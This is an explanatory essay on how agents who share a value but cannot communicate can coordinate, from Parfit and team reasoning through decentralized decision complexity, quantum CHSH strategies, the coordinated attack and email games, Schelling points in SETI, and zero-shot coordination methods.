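In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) calls Regan's project misguided. He argues that if act utilitarianism needs to condemn what Whiff and Poof do when neither pushes, it can apply its test to sets of acts as well as to single ones. Poof's act is part of the circumstances when Whiff asks "what should I do?", but not when the question is "what should we do?" So each acts rightly, even though together they act wrongly. This is no more contradictory than saying that people who are each weak can be strong together.

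Toby Ord makes a similar suggestion in a comment on the 2010 post. The post's author replies that individuals, not sets, make decisions, so it is unclear what force an "ought" has when it applies to a set. Parfit agrees that individuals make the decisions. His extended theory concerns objective rightness, which depends on all the facts, but he thinks agents should be guided by subjective rightness, which depends on what they have reason to believe.

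He illustrates the difference with ten miners trapped in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Another gate does the reverse, and a third saves nine wherever they are. You should close the third, even though you know it isn't objectively right.

So in practice, Whiff and Poof should each maximise expected value, which requires predicting what the other will do. Parfit thinks this is easy, because the uniquely best outcome stands out as the one to aim for. His reasoning need not be circular, since neither agent has to know already that the theory tells the other to push. Pushing would be just as obvious to two egoists whose interests coincided.

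The option that stands out may not be the best one. If two rescuers can match their choices in three ways, one saving nine lives and the other two saving ten each, Parfit expects them to choose the one that saves nine, because it is unique. If they aimed for ten, each would have to guess which of the two options the other meant.

Parfit admits that a credible joker could convince each agent that the other won't push, and that act utilitarianism would then tell both not to push. He blames the joker, and argues that agents who ignored their evidence about each other would lose more often than they gained. His solution suits people who find the same things obvious. But what a mind finds obvious depends on its psychology, so two civilisations could share all their values and still find different things obvious.

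### What should we do?

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed an account of choice, called team reasoning, that needs no such prediction at the outset. An agent first asks "what should we do?" and then does its part.

Woodard explains the difference using the table of outcomes. An individual reasoner holds the other player's choice fixed and so compares outcomes only along a single row or column. The 10 and the 6 are diagonally opposite, so an individual reasoner never compares them. A team reasoner starts by comparing the pair's patterns of behaviour, and so sees that the pattern yielding 10 is better than the one yielding 6.

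People choose the high option in High-Low games, but this doesn't show that they reason as a team, since someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to pick either option will choose it too. Experimenters have therefore looked at games in which team reasoning and rival theories predict different choices. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective Rationality in Interactive Decisions*, used games with a single equilibrium that was not the best joint outcome, and most players preferred the team's choice. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments on coordination. One strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported a rival theory in which players respond to what they think others would pick without much reflection. It seems that people sometimes reason as a team, depending on the setting, but these experiments don't show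 whether other kinds of distant agents would.

Team reasoning requires no loyalty or fellow feeling. Woodard distinguishes acting as part of a group from acting for the group's sake. For example, someone might help push a car up a hill just to keep fit. This distinction partly answers the worry that team reasoning assumes what it needs to explain, by supposing that the agents already think of themselves as "we". Agents with the same impartial value sacrifice nothing by asking what they should do together.

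The rest of the worry remains, because Whiff gains nothing by reasoning as part of a team if Poof doesn't. Regan deals with this by having agents first identify who is willing to co-operate. Woodard rejects that condition, drawing on a case from Bernard Williams. George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family, can find work only in chemical weapons research, which he abhors. If he refuses, someone equally capable will take the job. Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, since refusing is his part in the best thing the chemists could do together, even though the others won't do theirs.

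Woodard allows that other reasons may outweigh this one, so an agent need not be reckless. But it is hard to see how agents who care only about the outcome could accept such a reason. If Poof will certainly not push, then Whiff's pushing lowers the value of the outcome from 6 to 0, even if it would have fitted well into a plan that nobody is carrying out.

### The altruist's dilemma

A large group can also be caught in this trap. Regan discusses a tyranny with 1,000 subjects, where an uprising by 500 would succeed and a smaller one would only get the rebels killed. If nobody rebels, every subject acts rightly by act-utilitarian standards. Jan Narveson suggested that one person could set an example by running through the streets with a gun. Isolated agents cannot set each other examples, and Regan answers that an example might persuade nobody anyway, even if all the subjects were utilitarians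 and knew it.

Hayward's *Doing Our "Best"?* describes Henry, who is leaving university and wants to do as much good as he can. An advisory organisation tells him that political reform would be immensely valuable but needs too many people, so he should find a well-paid job and give to charity. Then Henry realises that his equally idealistic friends are getting the same advice. Reform is unlikely largely because people like them conclude that it is.

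Suppose there are 100 graduates, and each can either donate or campaign. Each donation adds 1 unit of value. Campaigning adds nothing unless all 100 do it, in which case the resulting reform is worth 200. If everyone donates, the total is 100, and no one can increase it by campaigning alone. Hayward argues that treating the others' choices as coin tosses makes the problem worse. The chance that all 99 others campaign is then about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so a graduate who reasons this way should donate.

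This result depends on how many campaigners the reform needs. If it needed only 60, the chance that exactly 59 of the others had joined would be about 1.3%. Henry's participation would then be worth about 2.6, and he should campaign.

Team reasoning tells everyone to campaign. But Hayward points out that it is best for Henry to follow team reasoning only if enough of the others will too, so choosing how to reason is itself a coordination problem. The graduates return to charity if they settle it by predicting each other, and choose team reasoning if they settle it as a team. Hayward concludes that there are two legitimate kinds of utilitarian reason, and that often there is no fact about which is better to follow until the agents have acted.

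His practical answer is for people to become co-operators by default, through habits, principles and solidarity. If Henry can count on his friends to campaign, then he has both kinds of reason to join them. Laws and institutions can help create that expectation. Isolated civilisations can't reform each other in this way, though each might already have such habits when it lost contact.

### When doing one's own best is enough

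Some common-payoff games have no such trap. In *Team Decision Problems* (1962), the economist Roy Radner studied teams whose members share an aim but have different information, as do distant civilisations with the same value. He found conditions under which a plan that no single member can improve is the team's best possible plan.

Suppose each agent chooses an amount of something, and the value is a smooth, concave function of all the amounts together. Smooth means that the function's graph has no kinks. Concave means that the plan halfway between any two joint plans is worth at least the average of their values.

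The proof is easiest to see for two agents with no uncertainty, each free to choose a little more or a little less. If neither can raise *V* by changing only its own amount, the graph of *V* has zero slope in each agent's direction. On a smooth surface, the slope in any other direction is a combination of those two slopes, so it is also zero. A concave surface never rises above a point where it is level in every direction, so no joint change can improve the plan.

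Under uncertainty, a plan specifies an amount for each thing an agent might observe. An average of concave functions is concave, so the argument still holds, given some technical conditions.

If the value function *V* is not smooth, the group can fall short of its best even when each agent does its best given what the others do. Suppose two civilisations contribute amounts *x* and *y* to a project, and *V* equals the smaller contribution. This function is concave but has a kink wherever *x* = *y*. If both contribute nothing, neither can raise *V* by contributing alone, but they can raise it by contributing together.

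Whiff and Poof fall outside the theorem because there is no halfway point between pushing a button and not pushing it. We can create one by letting them push with probabilities *p* and *q*. The expected value is then

*V* = 10*pq* + 6(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

*V* is a smooth function of the agents' probabilities of pushing, but it is not concave. If each pushes with probability one half, which is halfway between both pushing (10) and neither pushing (6), *V* is 4, below the average of 8. Randomising also adds another point where the agents can get stuck. If each pushes with probability 0.375, neither can raise *V* by changing alone, and *V* is only 3.75.

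The theorem applies to the civilisations that divide their resources between music and mathematics, because √*A* + √*B* is concave and is smooth as long as there is some of each. The only plans that neither civilisation can improve alone are the best ones, in which the two pursuits get equal totals. But there are many such plans, since the civilisations can specialise in different pursuits or each split its effort between the two.

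Radner's theorem guarantees that each of these plans is best, but it doesn't guarantee that the civilisations will follow the same one. If each devotes itself to music, expecting the other to take mathematics, they duplicate each other's work. This problem disappears if the value is strictly concave, meaning that a plan halfway between two different plans is always worth more than the average of their values. There is then at most one best plan, and no other stable plan that the agents could mistake for it.

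## What can be arranged before the agents part?

Agents who meet before they part can agree on a joint policy. Suppose settlers leave a common home in two ships, bound for galaxies so far apart that the two groups and their descendants will never be in contact again. A policy for one ship assigns an action to everything its settlers might observe. A joint policy is a pair of these policies, one for each ship.

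A joint policy selects the better equilibrium in the High-Low game, where Whiff and Poof each had to guess whether the other would push. The settlers agree before leaving that both crews will push, and a crew that expects the other to follow the plan has no reason to deviate. The agreement doesn't have to be binding or even very reliable, since each crew only needs to be more than 37.5% confident that the other will push. Settlers who grew up together have reason to be that confident, for example because they have seen each other keep agreements.

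An agreement can also give identical ships different tasks. The two civilisations that could each pursue only music or only mathematics could not tell which of them should pursue which. Music was slightly more valuable, and if each civilisation tossed a coin, the average value would be about 1.79. Settlers can agree before they leave that the first ship will pursue music and the second mathematics, or the reverse, and either agreement gives the full 2.1.

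### Would a shared random number help?

The two ships could also carry identical lists of random numbers and use them to choose their actions. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies with shared randomness are the broadest class that agents can carry out without communicating, unless they use quantum physics. But when all agents receive the same payoffs, a random list is never better than the best fixed policy.

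To see why, suppose the number *x* comes up with probability *q*(*x*). Once the crews have read it, they follow some fixed joint policy, whose expected value we can write as *V*(*x*). The expected value of the whole arrangement is

Σ *q*(*x*) *V*(*x*).

This is an average of the values of fixed policies, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So the settlers would do at least as well without the list if they always followed the best of those policies. Brandenburger and La Mura (2011) prove this for a wide class of team problems in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, assuming that the random signal is independent of the circumstances the team faces. Otherwise the signal would also be a source of information.

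Their proof doesn't cover cases where an agent can't tell which part of the plan is its own. In one of their examples, two people each choose one step of a two-step task, without knowing whether the other has already acted. The payoff is 4 if they do the steps in order, 1 if they both do the first step, and 0 if whoever acts first does the second step. If both have to follow the same fixed rule, they can get at most 1. If each independently does the first step with probability 2/3, they average 4/3. If they each draw one card from a pair, with one card for each step, they average 2. But if each is equally likely to act first, they would also average 2 by agreeing that Ann always does the first step and Bob the second. The cards help only because they give the two people different roles, and settlers can assign different roles by naming their ships.

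### The cost of separate observations

A joint policy doesn't remove every disadvantage of isolation, because each crew must still act only on its own observations. Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* studies how a group with common interests and beliefs should divide information among its members. We can adapt a small example from Brandenburger and La Mura to show how much value a team loses when one member lacks information.

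Ann and Bob have settled in different galaxies. One of two conditions holds throughout the universe, and only Ann can observe which.

- With probability 1/3 the condition is the rare one. Ann can then play safe, which secures a value of 1 whatever Bob does, or take a chance, which yields 2 if Bob goes left and 0 if he goes right.
- With probability 2/3 it is the common one. Ann's choice then makes no difference, and the value is 2 if Bob goes right and 0 if he goes left.

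The four possible plans have these expected values:

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the chance | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Ann plays safe | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The best plan is for Ann to play safe and Bob to go right, which is worth 5/3. If Bob could observe the condition too, he would go left whenever it was the rare one, Ann would take the chance, and the value would always be 2. Without that observation, the best plan is worth 1/3 less, and no agreement can make up the difference, even though Ann and Bob want the same thing and trust each other completely.

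### The best policy may be too hard to find

Settlers who want the best joint policy also have to find it, and the number of candidates grows very quickly. Suppose two colonies each make one yes-or-no observation a year for ten years and choose between two actions after each observation. Each colony has to plan for 2,046 possible histories, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹² joint policies, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

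Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method, including one that avoids checking every policy, can always determine in polynomial time whether any policy achieves a given total value over a limited number of steps. Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

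| Who decides | What they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Everything relevant | P-complete, so solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent | Only part of it | PSPACE-complete, so probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents | Different parts | NEXP-complete, so certainly not solvable in polynomial time |

In the worst case, the problem for several agents probably takes doubly exponential time, in which even the exponent grows exponentially.

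The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square grid so that neighbouring tiles always fit together. Each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a type of tile for it. The agents lose a point if no correct tiling has both tiles in those squares. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid. Twenty binary digits can specify a grid with a million squares on each side, but the agents' plan has to cover about a trillion squares.

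Neither agent in this puzzle affects what the other sees or can do, so the result applies even to causally isolated agents. If both agents saw both squares, they would only have to find a pair of tiles that fit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, a single up-to-date estimate of the situation that all the agents share.

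These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of problem that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P, including some in which the agents' observations are independent of each other. When the best policy is too hard to find, the settlers can agree on a good one. They should still agree before they leave, because two crews who search separately may choose different policies, and one crew's part of its policy may not work with the other crew's part of another.

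### The CHSH game

There is one way to do better than every ordinary policy without sending a message. In the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, each of two distant stations receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and answers with a bit of its own. Neither sees the other's bit. They win by giving different answers if both receive 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. Both stations get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so this is a common-payoff game.

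If both stations always answer 0, they win in three of the four equally likely cases, or 75% of the time. No fixed plan does better. Write *a*₀ and *a*₁ for the first station's answers when it receives 0 and 1, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ for the second station's. To win every time they would need

*a*₀ = *b*₀, *a*₀ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₀ and *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last, so every fixed plan fails in at least one case. Shared random numbers can't help, because they only select which fixed plan the agents follow.

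Now suppose that before the stations separated, they prepared two entangled particles, so that the results of measuring one are correlated with the results of measuring the other. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes the best strategy. Each station measures its particle at an angle that depends on its bit and gives the result as its answer. The first station uses 0° if it receives 0 and 45° if it receives 1. The second uses 22.5° if it receives 0 and −22.5° if it receives 1. Quantum theory predicts that measurements at angles *α* and *β* will agree with probability cos²(*α* − *β*).

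In the three cases where the answers should match, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the answers match with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85.4%. If both stations receive 1, the answers should differ. The angles are then 67.5° apart, so the answers match about 14.6% of the time and differ about 85.4% of the time. The stations therefore win about 85.4% of the time whatever bits they receive, which is the highest rate any strategy using entanglement can achieve.

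Neither station can learn anything from this about the other's bit, so no message travels faster than light. The first station gets each result half the time, whichever angle the second station uses. Its record looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and the pattern appears only if somebody compares the two records. More generally, Gardiner and colleagues point out that in every policy that uses shared entanglement, the probabilities of one group's actions do not depend on what the others observe.

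In some games, entanglement lets players who can't communicate do as well as players who can. Cleve and colleagues describe one based on a three-by-three grid of 0s and 1s in which every row must have an even sum and every column an odd sum. No such grid exists, because the rows would make the total even and the columns odd. One player fills in a randomly chosen row or column with the right kind of sum, and the other fills in one of its squares, also chosen at random. They win if they agree about that square. Without entanglement they can win at most 17 times in 18, but if they share entangled particles they can win every time.

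This assumes that the particles stay entangled until the stations need them, and each measurement uses up a pair. Entanglement doesn't help Whiff and Poof, who have nothing to observe and can already get the full 10 by agreeing to push. It can help only when the agents observe different things and success depends on how their answers combine.

### The coordinated attack problem

If settlers part without a complete plan, sending a few messages later may do little to help them agree on one, because some of the messages may get lost. The coordinated attack problem illustrates this difficulty. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and will defeat the enemy only if they attack together. They can communicate only by a messenger, who might be captured. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends back a confirmation,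 but won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of confirmations is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose a procedure let them attack after a certain number of messages had arrived, and no smaller number would do. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would have to attack even if that message didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no smaller number would do. The only possibility left is an attack after no messages, but the generals have no plan to attack if they hear nothing, so they never attack.

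The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one more level of this knowledge.

The result depends on three assumptions:

1. Every message might fail to arrive.
2. Neither general will attack if no messages arrive.
3. Neither will attack without being certain that the other will too.

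Settlers can avoid the second assumption by agreeing on a date for action while they are still together. According to Halpern and Moses, a group can acquire common knowledge by being present together when something happens, so the agreement can be common knowledge. The passing of the date can also become common knowledge if everyone has access to the same clock. Agreeing before departure matters because unreliable messages can't produce common knowledge of anything that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them.

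The third assumption is also very strong. Suppose a joint attack is worth 10, a lone attack is worth −20, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the first general attacks and the second attacks on receiving a message that has a 99% chance of arriving, the expected value is 9.7. A general who cared only about the outcome would accept the 1% risk.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes two players who fail to coordinate even though they don't insist on certainty. Each chooses A or B. Usually A is the right choice for both, but sometimes B is. The following payoffs have the structure of Rubinstein's game, but the numbers are illustrative.

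| | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 10 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 10 each |
| One chooses each | −20 for the one who chose B, 0 for the other | −20 for the one who chose B, 0 for the other |

Only the first player learns which choice is right. If it is B, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically confirms it. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Suppose A is right 80% of the time and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

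If A is right, the first player chooses A. If the second player receives nothing, A is almost certainly right, so he chooses A too. Now suppose B is right but the first player receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (99% of 1%). The first possibility is slightly more likely, at about 50.3%, and in that case the second player will choose A. Even if he chooses B in the other case, her expected payoff is about −5 from choosing B and 0 from choosing A, so she chooses A.

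The same reasoning applies to the second player if he receives one message and no more, and to every later stage. Both players therefore choose A however many messages arrive, and they average 8. They would average more than 9.9 if the first player always made the right choice and the second chose B after receiving at least one message. But the first player would abandon that plan whenever she received no confirmation.

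In Rubinstein's game, a player who receives no confirmation has a reason to abandon the plan, because she escapes the loss if she chooses A while the other player chooses B. Agents who share an impartial value don't have this reason, because a mismatch is equally bad for both. Suppose it is worth −20 to each. If the first player receives no confirmation, choosing B still has an expected value of about −5, but choosing A now has one of about −10, because the second player may already have chosen B. She should therefore keep to the plan. The plan has a value of 9.94, and neither player can improve on it by changing her strategy alone.

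Impartial players can still get stuck always choosing A, because anyone who switches to B alone causes a mismatch. An agreement made before they part is enough to avoid this, and they need only one message to carry it out.

Even with Rubinstein's original payoffs, the result depends on other disputed assumptions. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that models of this game and of the coordinated attack predict failure where it would be rational to coordinate. He rejects their assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are rational. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* argues that players can choose the riskier and more rewarding action under a different system of messages, if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake. By contrast, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with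 more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet in smaller groups.

### What if the settlers change?

The scenario so far assumes that the settlers' descendants keep both the plan and the values behind it. A policy can handle changes the settlers foresaw, because it already assigns an action to each observation they considered possible. If something unforeseen happens, each colony has to extend the plan on its own, and the colonies may extend it differently.

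If it became possible to simulate people on computers, each ship could carry copies of the leaders who made the plan. A colony facing an unforeseen decision could ask the copies for advice, and also ask what they would advise in each situation the other colony might be facing. This would work only while the other colony also followed its copies' advice. The living leaders of each colony would have new experiences, and their values might change until the copies no longer represented them. Only colonies still within range of each other could correct any differences, by exchanging messages every million years or so.

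The settlers can allow for some of this drift in the plan itself. Suppose each colony has a 0.1% chance per million years of abandoning the plan, independently of the other, and that a colony that has abandoned it won't push. As with co-operators who can't identify each other, the colonies should push only while each is more than 75% likely to be still following the plan, so the plan should expire after about 288 million years. Without an agreed expiry date, two colonies still following the plan might each go on expecting the other to push for nearly 700 million years longer.

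They could instead try to prevent drift by freezing their values, perhaps in a constitution that nobody can amend. But leaders whose values never change may come to seem archaic to the people they govern, and a colony might have to freeze everyone's values to prevent that. The colony would also lose the chance to correct any moral mistakes its founders made.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers how to enforce a much shorter list of rules. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI powerful enough to overcome anyone in the colony the probe founded. This "nightwatchman" would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also stop them from launching further probes that didn't carry a copy of it. Enforcement has to be local because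 news of a violation could take millions of years to reach another galaxy, and by then punishment might be useless.

Forethought acknowledges that this could lock in a bad set of rules, and that a single bug could affect every colony if every nightwatchman had the same design. Using many designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless someone could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

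A nightwatchman of this kind would prevent certain disasters, but it wouldn't make colonies do their part in a joint policy. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules only while their signals could still reach it. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies lose causal contact, since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. A colony could still create suffering within its own galaxy, though. A nightwatchman meant to hold colonies to a joint policy would have to stay on after that point, because that is when they would have no other way to coordinate.

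## How can agents who have never met choose matching actions?

Civilisations that arose independently never had a chance to agree on a plan, so each must work out alone what to do. They may need to do the same thing, like the drivers on the narrow road, or different things, like the civilisations that could each pursue only music or only mathematics. Two agents who think alike and describe their options alike will do the same thing without trying, provided neither chooses at random. This helps when they need to match, as the drivers do, but makes it harder for them to divide up tasks.

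### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can choose the same thing without talking. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, retells his example of players who have to find each other in New York City without having arranged a place or time. Searching at random would be almost hopeless, but each player can ask where the others are likely to go, and head for a famous landmark at noon. The landmark is a focal point, or Schelling point. It stands out to all the players, so each expects the others to choose it. In 2006 an American television programme had people play this game, and they found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

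In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested whether people deliberately look for such options. They asked one group to give any answer they liked to requests such as "Name any flower", and another group to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner. Geurts (2015) lists some of the results in lecture slides. The table gives the most common answer in each group.

| Request | Answering freely | Trying to match |
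|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |
| Any colour | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| Any year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |

Two people drawn at random from those trying to match would name the same year about 39% of the time, compared with at most 6% for two people drawn from those who answered freely.

Among people trying to match, 40% wrote down the number 1, compared with 4.5% of those who answered freely. Those trying to match seem to have looked for a rule that leads to a single answer, rather than just naming their favourites. For example, 1 is the smallest positive whole number, and 1990 was presumably the year of the experiment.

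Focal points can lose much of their power when the players' interests differ even slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked players to imagine being randomly paired with a University of Chicago student and to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building. When the payoffs were equal, 90% of 60 players chose the Sears Tower, so two players drawn at random would choose the same building 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

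In another version, the payoffs were very slightly unequal. For example, one player might get 101 at the first building and 100 at the second, while the other got the reverse. Only 60% of 99 players chose the Sears Tower. If players in both roles chose it equally often, a random pair would match about 52% of the time, hardly better than tossing coins. Crawford and colleagues suggested, based on the pattern of failures, that players think only a few steps ahead about each other.

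Agents who share an impartial value are playing the version with equal payoffs, so neither building benefits one agent more than the other. But they could still disagree about the facts. If each estimates that a different option is 1% better, they may fail to match for much the same reason as the players in Chicago. To avoid this, both would have to give the landmark more weight than their small differences of opinion.

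### What would strangers find obvious?

The players in these experiments shared a language, a culture and a calendar, but strangers from different worlds share none of these. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) gives astronomers a practical reason to ask what such strangers would still have in common.

A civilisation that wants to be noticed and a searcher listening for it need to choose the same frequency without consulting each other. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed a radio wavelength of 21 centimetres, at which hydrogen, the most common element, naturally emits. Schelling cited their choice as an interstellar focal point. Astronomers have since proposed many other "magic frequencies". The civilisations have to choose before any contact, but they aren't causally isolated, since the signal can eventually arrive.

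Wright's own proposal starts with Max Planck, who in 1900 constructed units of measurement from constants of nature such as the speed of light. Planck thought these units would be meaningful even to "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". They include a unit of time, which gives a natural frequency, and a corresponding unit of energy, *E*_P. But a photon with this much energy would be far more energetic than any ever detected, and it couldn't travel far through space. So Wright scales the energy down by multiplying it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant *α*, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism:

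*E* = *E*_P *αⁿ*

Each whole number *n* gives one frequency. Setting *n* = 13 gives orange light, *n* = 15 gives a microwave signal at 26.2 gigahertz, and *n* = 16 gives a radio signal at 191 megahertz.

As Wright points out, a physicist elsewhere might have made different choices at almost every step:

- Planck's constant has two common versions, which differ by a factor of 2π.
- The smallest unit of charge could be that of the electron or that of a quark, which is a third as large.
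- The scaling factor could be any pure number, such as the base of natural logarithms.
- The mass of the electron could replace Planck's unit of energy as the starting point.
- Motion shifts frequencies, so both sides also need the same standard of rest. Candidates include the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the centre of the Galaxy and the Solar System.

The most obvious choice may depend on one's profession. Wright suggests that an observational astronomer might prefer frequencies that nature emits, such as hydrogen's, while a theoretical physicist might prefer fundamental constants. He concludes that no very strong argument favours his frequencies over the earlier proposals.

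Suppose six such choices each have two options that seem equally natural. That makes 64 recipes, so a sender and a searcher who each pick one at random have only a 1.6% chance of matching. But if they hedge by trying eight recipes each, they have a 68% chance of sharing at least one. Wright recommends that searchers look for signals at several related frequencies, and modern telescopes can already monitor billions of channels at once. Isolated civilisations can't hedge like this if each has to commit to one option.

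Mathematics sometimes provides no way to distinguish two options. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and every true statement of algebra about them remains true if we exchange them throughout. Mathematicians on two worlds could each name one of these roots *i*, and no theorem would show whether they had chosen the same one. Among the integers, however, 0 stands out because changing the sign of every number swaps 7 with −7, and likewise every other such pair, but leaves 0 unchanged. Agents who had to agree on an integer would therefore have a reason to choose 0.

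Agents can use physics to distinguish some options that geometry alone can't. Left and right are mirror images, but experiments on radioactive decay in the 1950s showed that the laws of physics are not the same for both. Every neutrino observed so far is left-handed, meaning that its spin and direction of travel are related like the turning and advance of a left-handed screw. Two civilisations that needed to build molecules of the same handedness could therefore both use neutrinos as a reference. But one might match the neutrino's handedness and the other choose the opposite, so they would still have to guess that matching is the more natural rule.

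Wright wonders whether every tradition of mathematics and physics would share some measure of simplicity. One candidate is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs. But focal points are likely to have short descriptions, and the fixed amount could easily be larger than the differences in their lengths.

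### Choosing without shared names

When strangers share an impartial value and one joint plan is clearly best by that value, the plan stands out to all of them, as pushing does for Whiff and Poof. If several plans tie for best, the shared value can sometimes single out a slightly worse one instead. For example, Parfit's two rescuers would save nine lives if both chose the unique option, but only five on average if each guessed between the two options that save ten.

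Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a training method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination is the machine-learning problem of getting programs to cooperate with partners they have never met. In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they pull the same one, and it is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A program that practises with a copy of itself will settle arbitrarily on one of the nine, so two programs that practised separately would match only about one time in nine. They would do much better if both pulled the tenth lever.

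The method makes a program practise with a copy of itself that uses different names for the options. Write *π* for the program's plan, and *φ* for any relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as one that shuffles the nine equal levers. The program should choose the plan that maximises the average of

*V*(*π*, *φ*(*π*))

over all such relabellings. A plan that depends on the name of a particular lever scores badly, because the name means something different to the partner. More generally, if *k* options are worth 1 each and a unique option is worth *u*, guessing gives 1/*k* on average, so the unique option is better whenever *u* is greater than 1/*k*.

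If *u* is exactly 1/*k*, the two plans tie. For example, if the rescuers' unique option saved only five lives, they would save five by both choosing it and an average of five by both guessing between the other two. But if one chose the unique option and the other guessed, they would save nobody.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Other-Play can fail because it leaves such ties unbroken. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the improved method is optimal by their formal definition of coordination without labels. But both agents need to use the same rule, and if the rule is arbitrary, strangers have no more reason to expect each other to use it than to choose a particular lever. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that their definition did not capture the original problem.

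Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) reach a similar conclusion in economics. They imagine a consultant who advises all the players and must give the same advice to players in symmetric positions. In some simple games, their conditions leave only one possible recommendation. In general, though, the number of acceptable recommendations grows as the players' description of the game includes more information. For example, one lever might be unique in its colour and another in its position. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics argue that players can choose among these recommendations only by appealing to a "meta-norm", a norm about which kind of recommendation to follow. Strangers may not have a meta-norm in common, even if they share a value.

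Players who meet repeatedly can use their past choices to tell apart options that were indistinguishable at first. Suppose two players choose among three such options and see the result after each round. If they match, they can repeat that choice, and if they don't, both can switch to the one option neither has tried. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) develops a general theory of this process, in which players choose at random until the history of play makes some option stand out. Isolated civilisations never see the result of any round, so they can't learn in this way.

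### Dividing the work

Agents who need to do different things have a harder problem. Suppose *n* identical agents face *n* equally valuable tasks, each agent can do only one, and a second agent on the same task adds nothing. If they all reason in the same way without randomising, they will all choose the same task or, if they have no common way of naming the tasks, make independent arbitrary choices.

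They can instead choose at random. Any given agent misses a particular task with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so all *n* agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ. The expected share of the tasks that somebody does is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ.

| Agents and tasks | Expected share done | Chance that every task gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.04% |
| Very many | 63% | Almost zero |

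If each task is valuable by itself, choosing tasks at random loses at most about 37% of the possible value. But if the tasks are valuable only if all of them are completed, even a group of only ten agents will almost certainly fail.

No other rule does better if all the agents follow it independently. Suppose the rule assigns probability *pₖ* to task *k*. The expected number of tasks done is then the sum, over all tasks, of

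1 − (1 − *pₖ*)ⁿ.

This expression rises more slowly as *pₖ* increases. Moving a little probability from a likelier task to a less likely one therefore increases the total, which is greatest when every task is equally likely. A random number that all the agents can see doesn't help, because identical agents all respond to it in the same way.

Having more agents can make up for the lack of coordination. If 50 agents each choose one of ten tasks at random, they do 99.5% of the tasks on average and have about a 95% chance of doing them all. But at least 40 of the agents duplicate somebody else's work.

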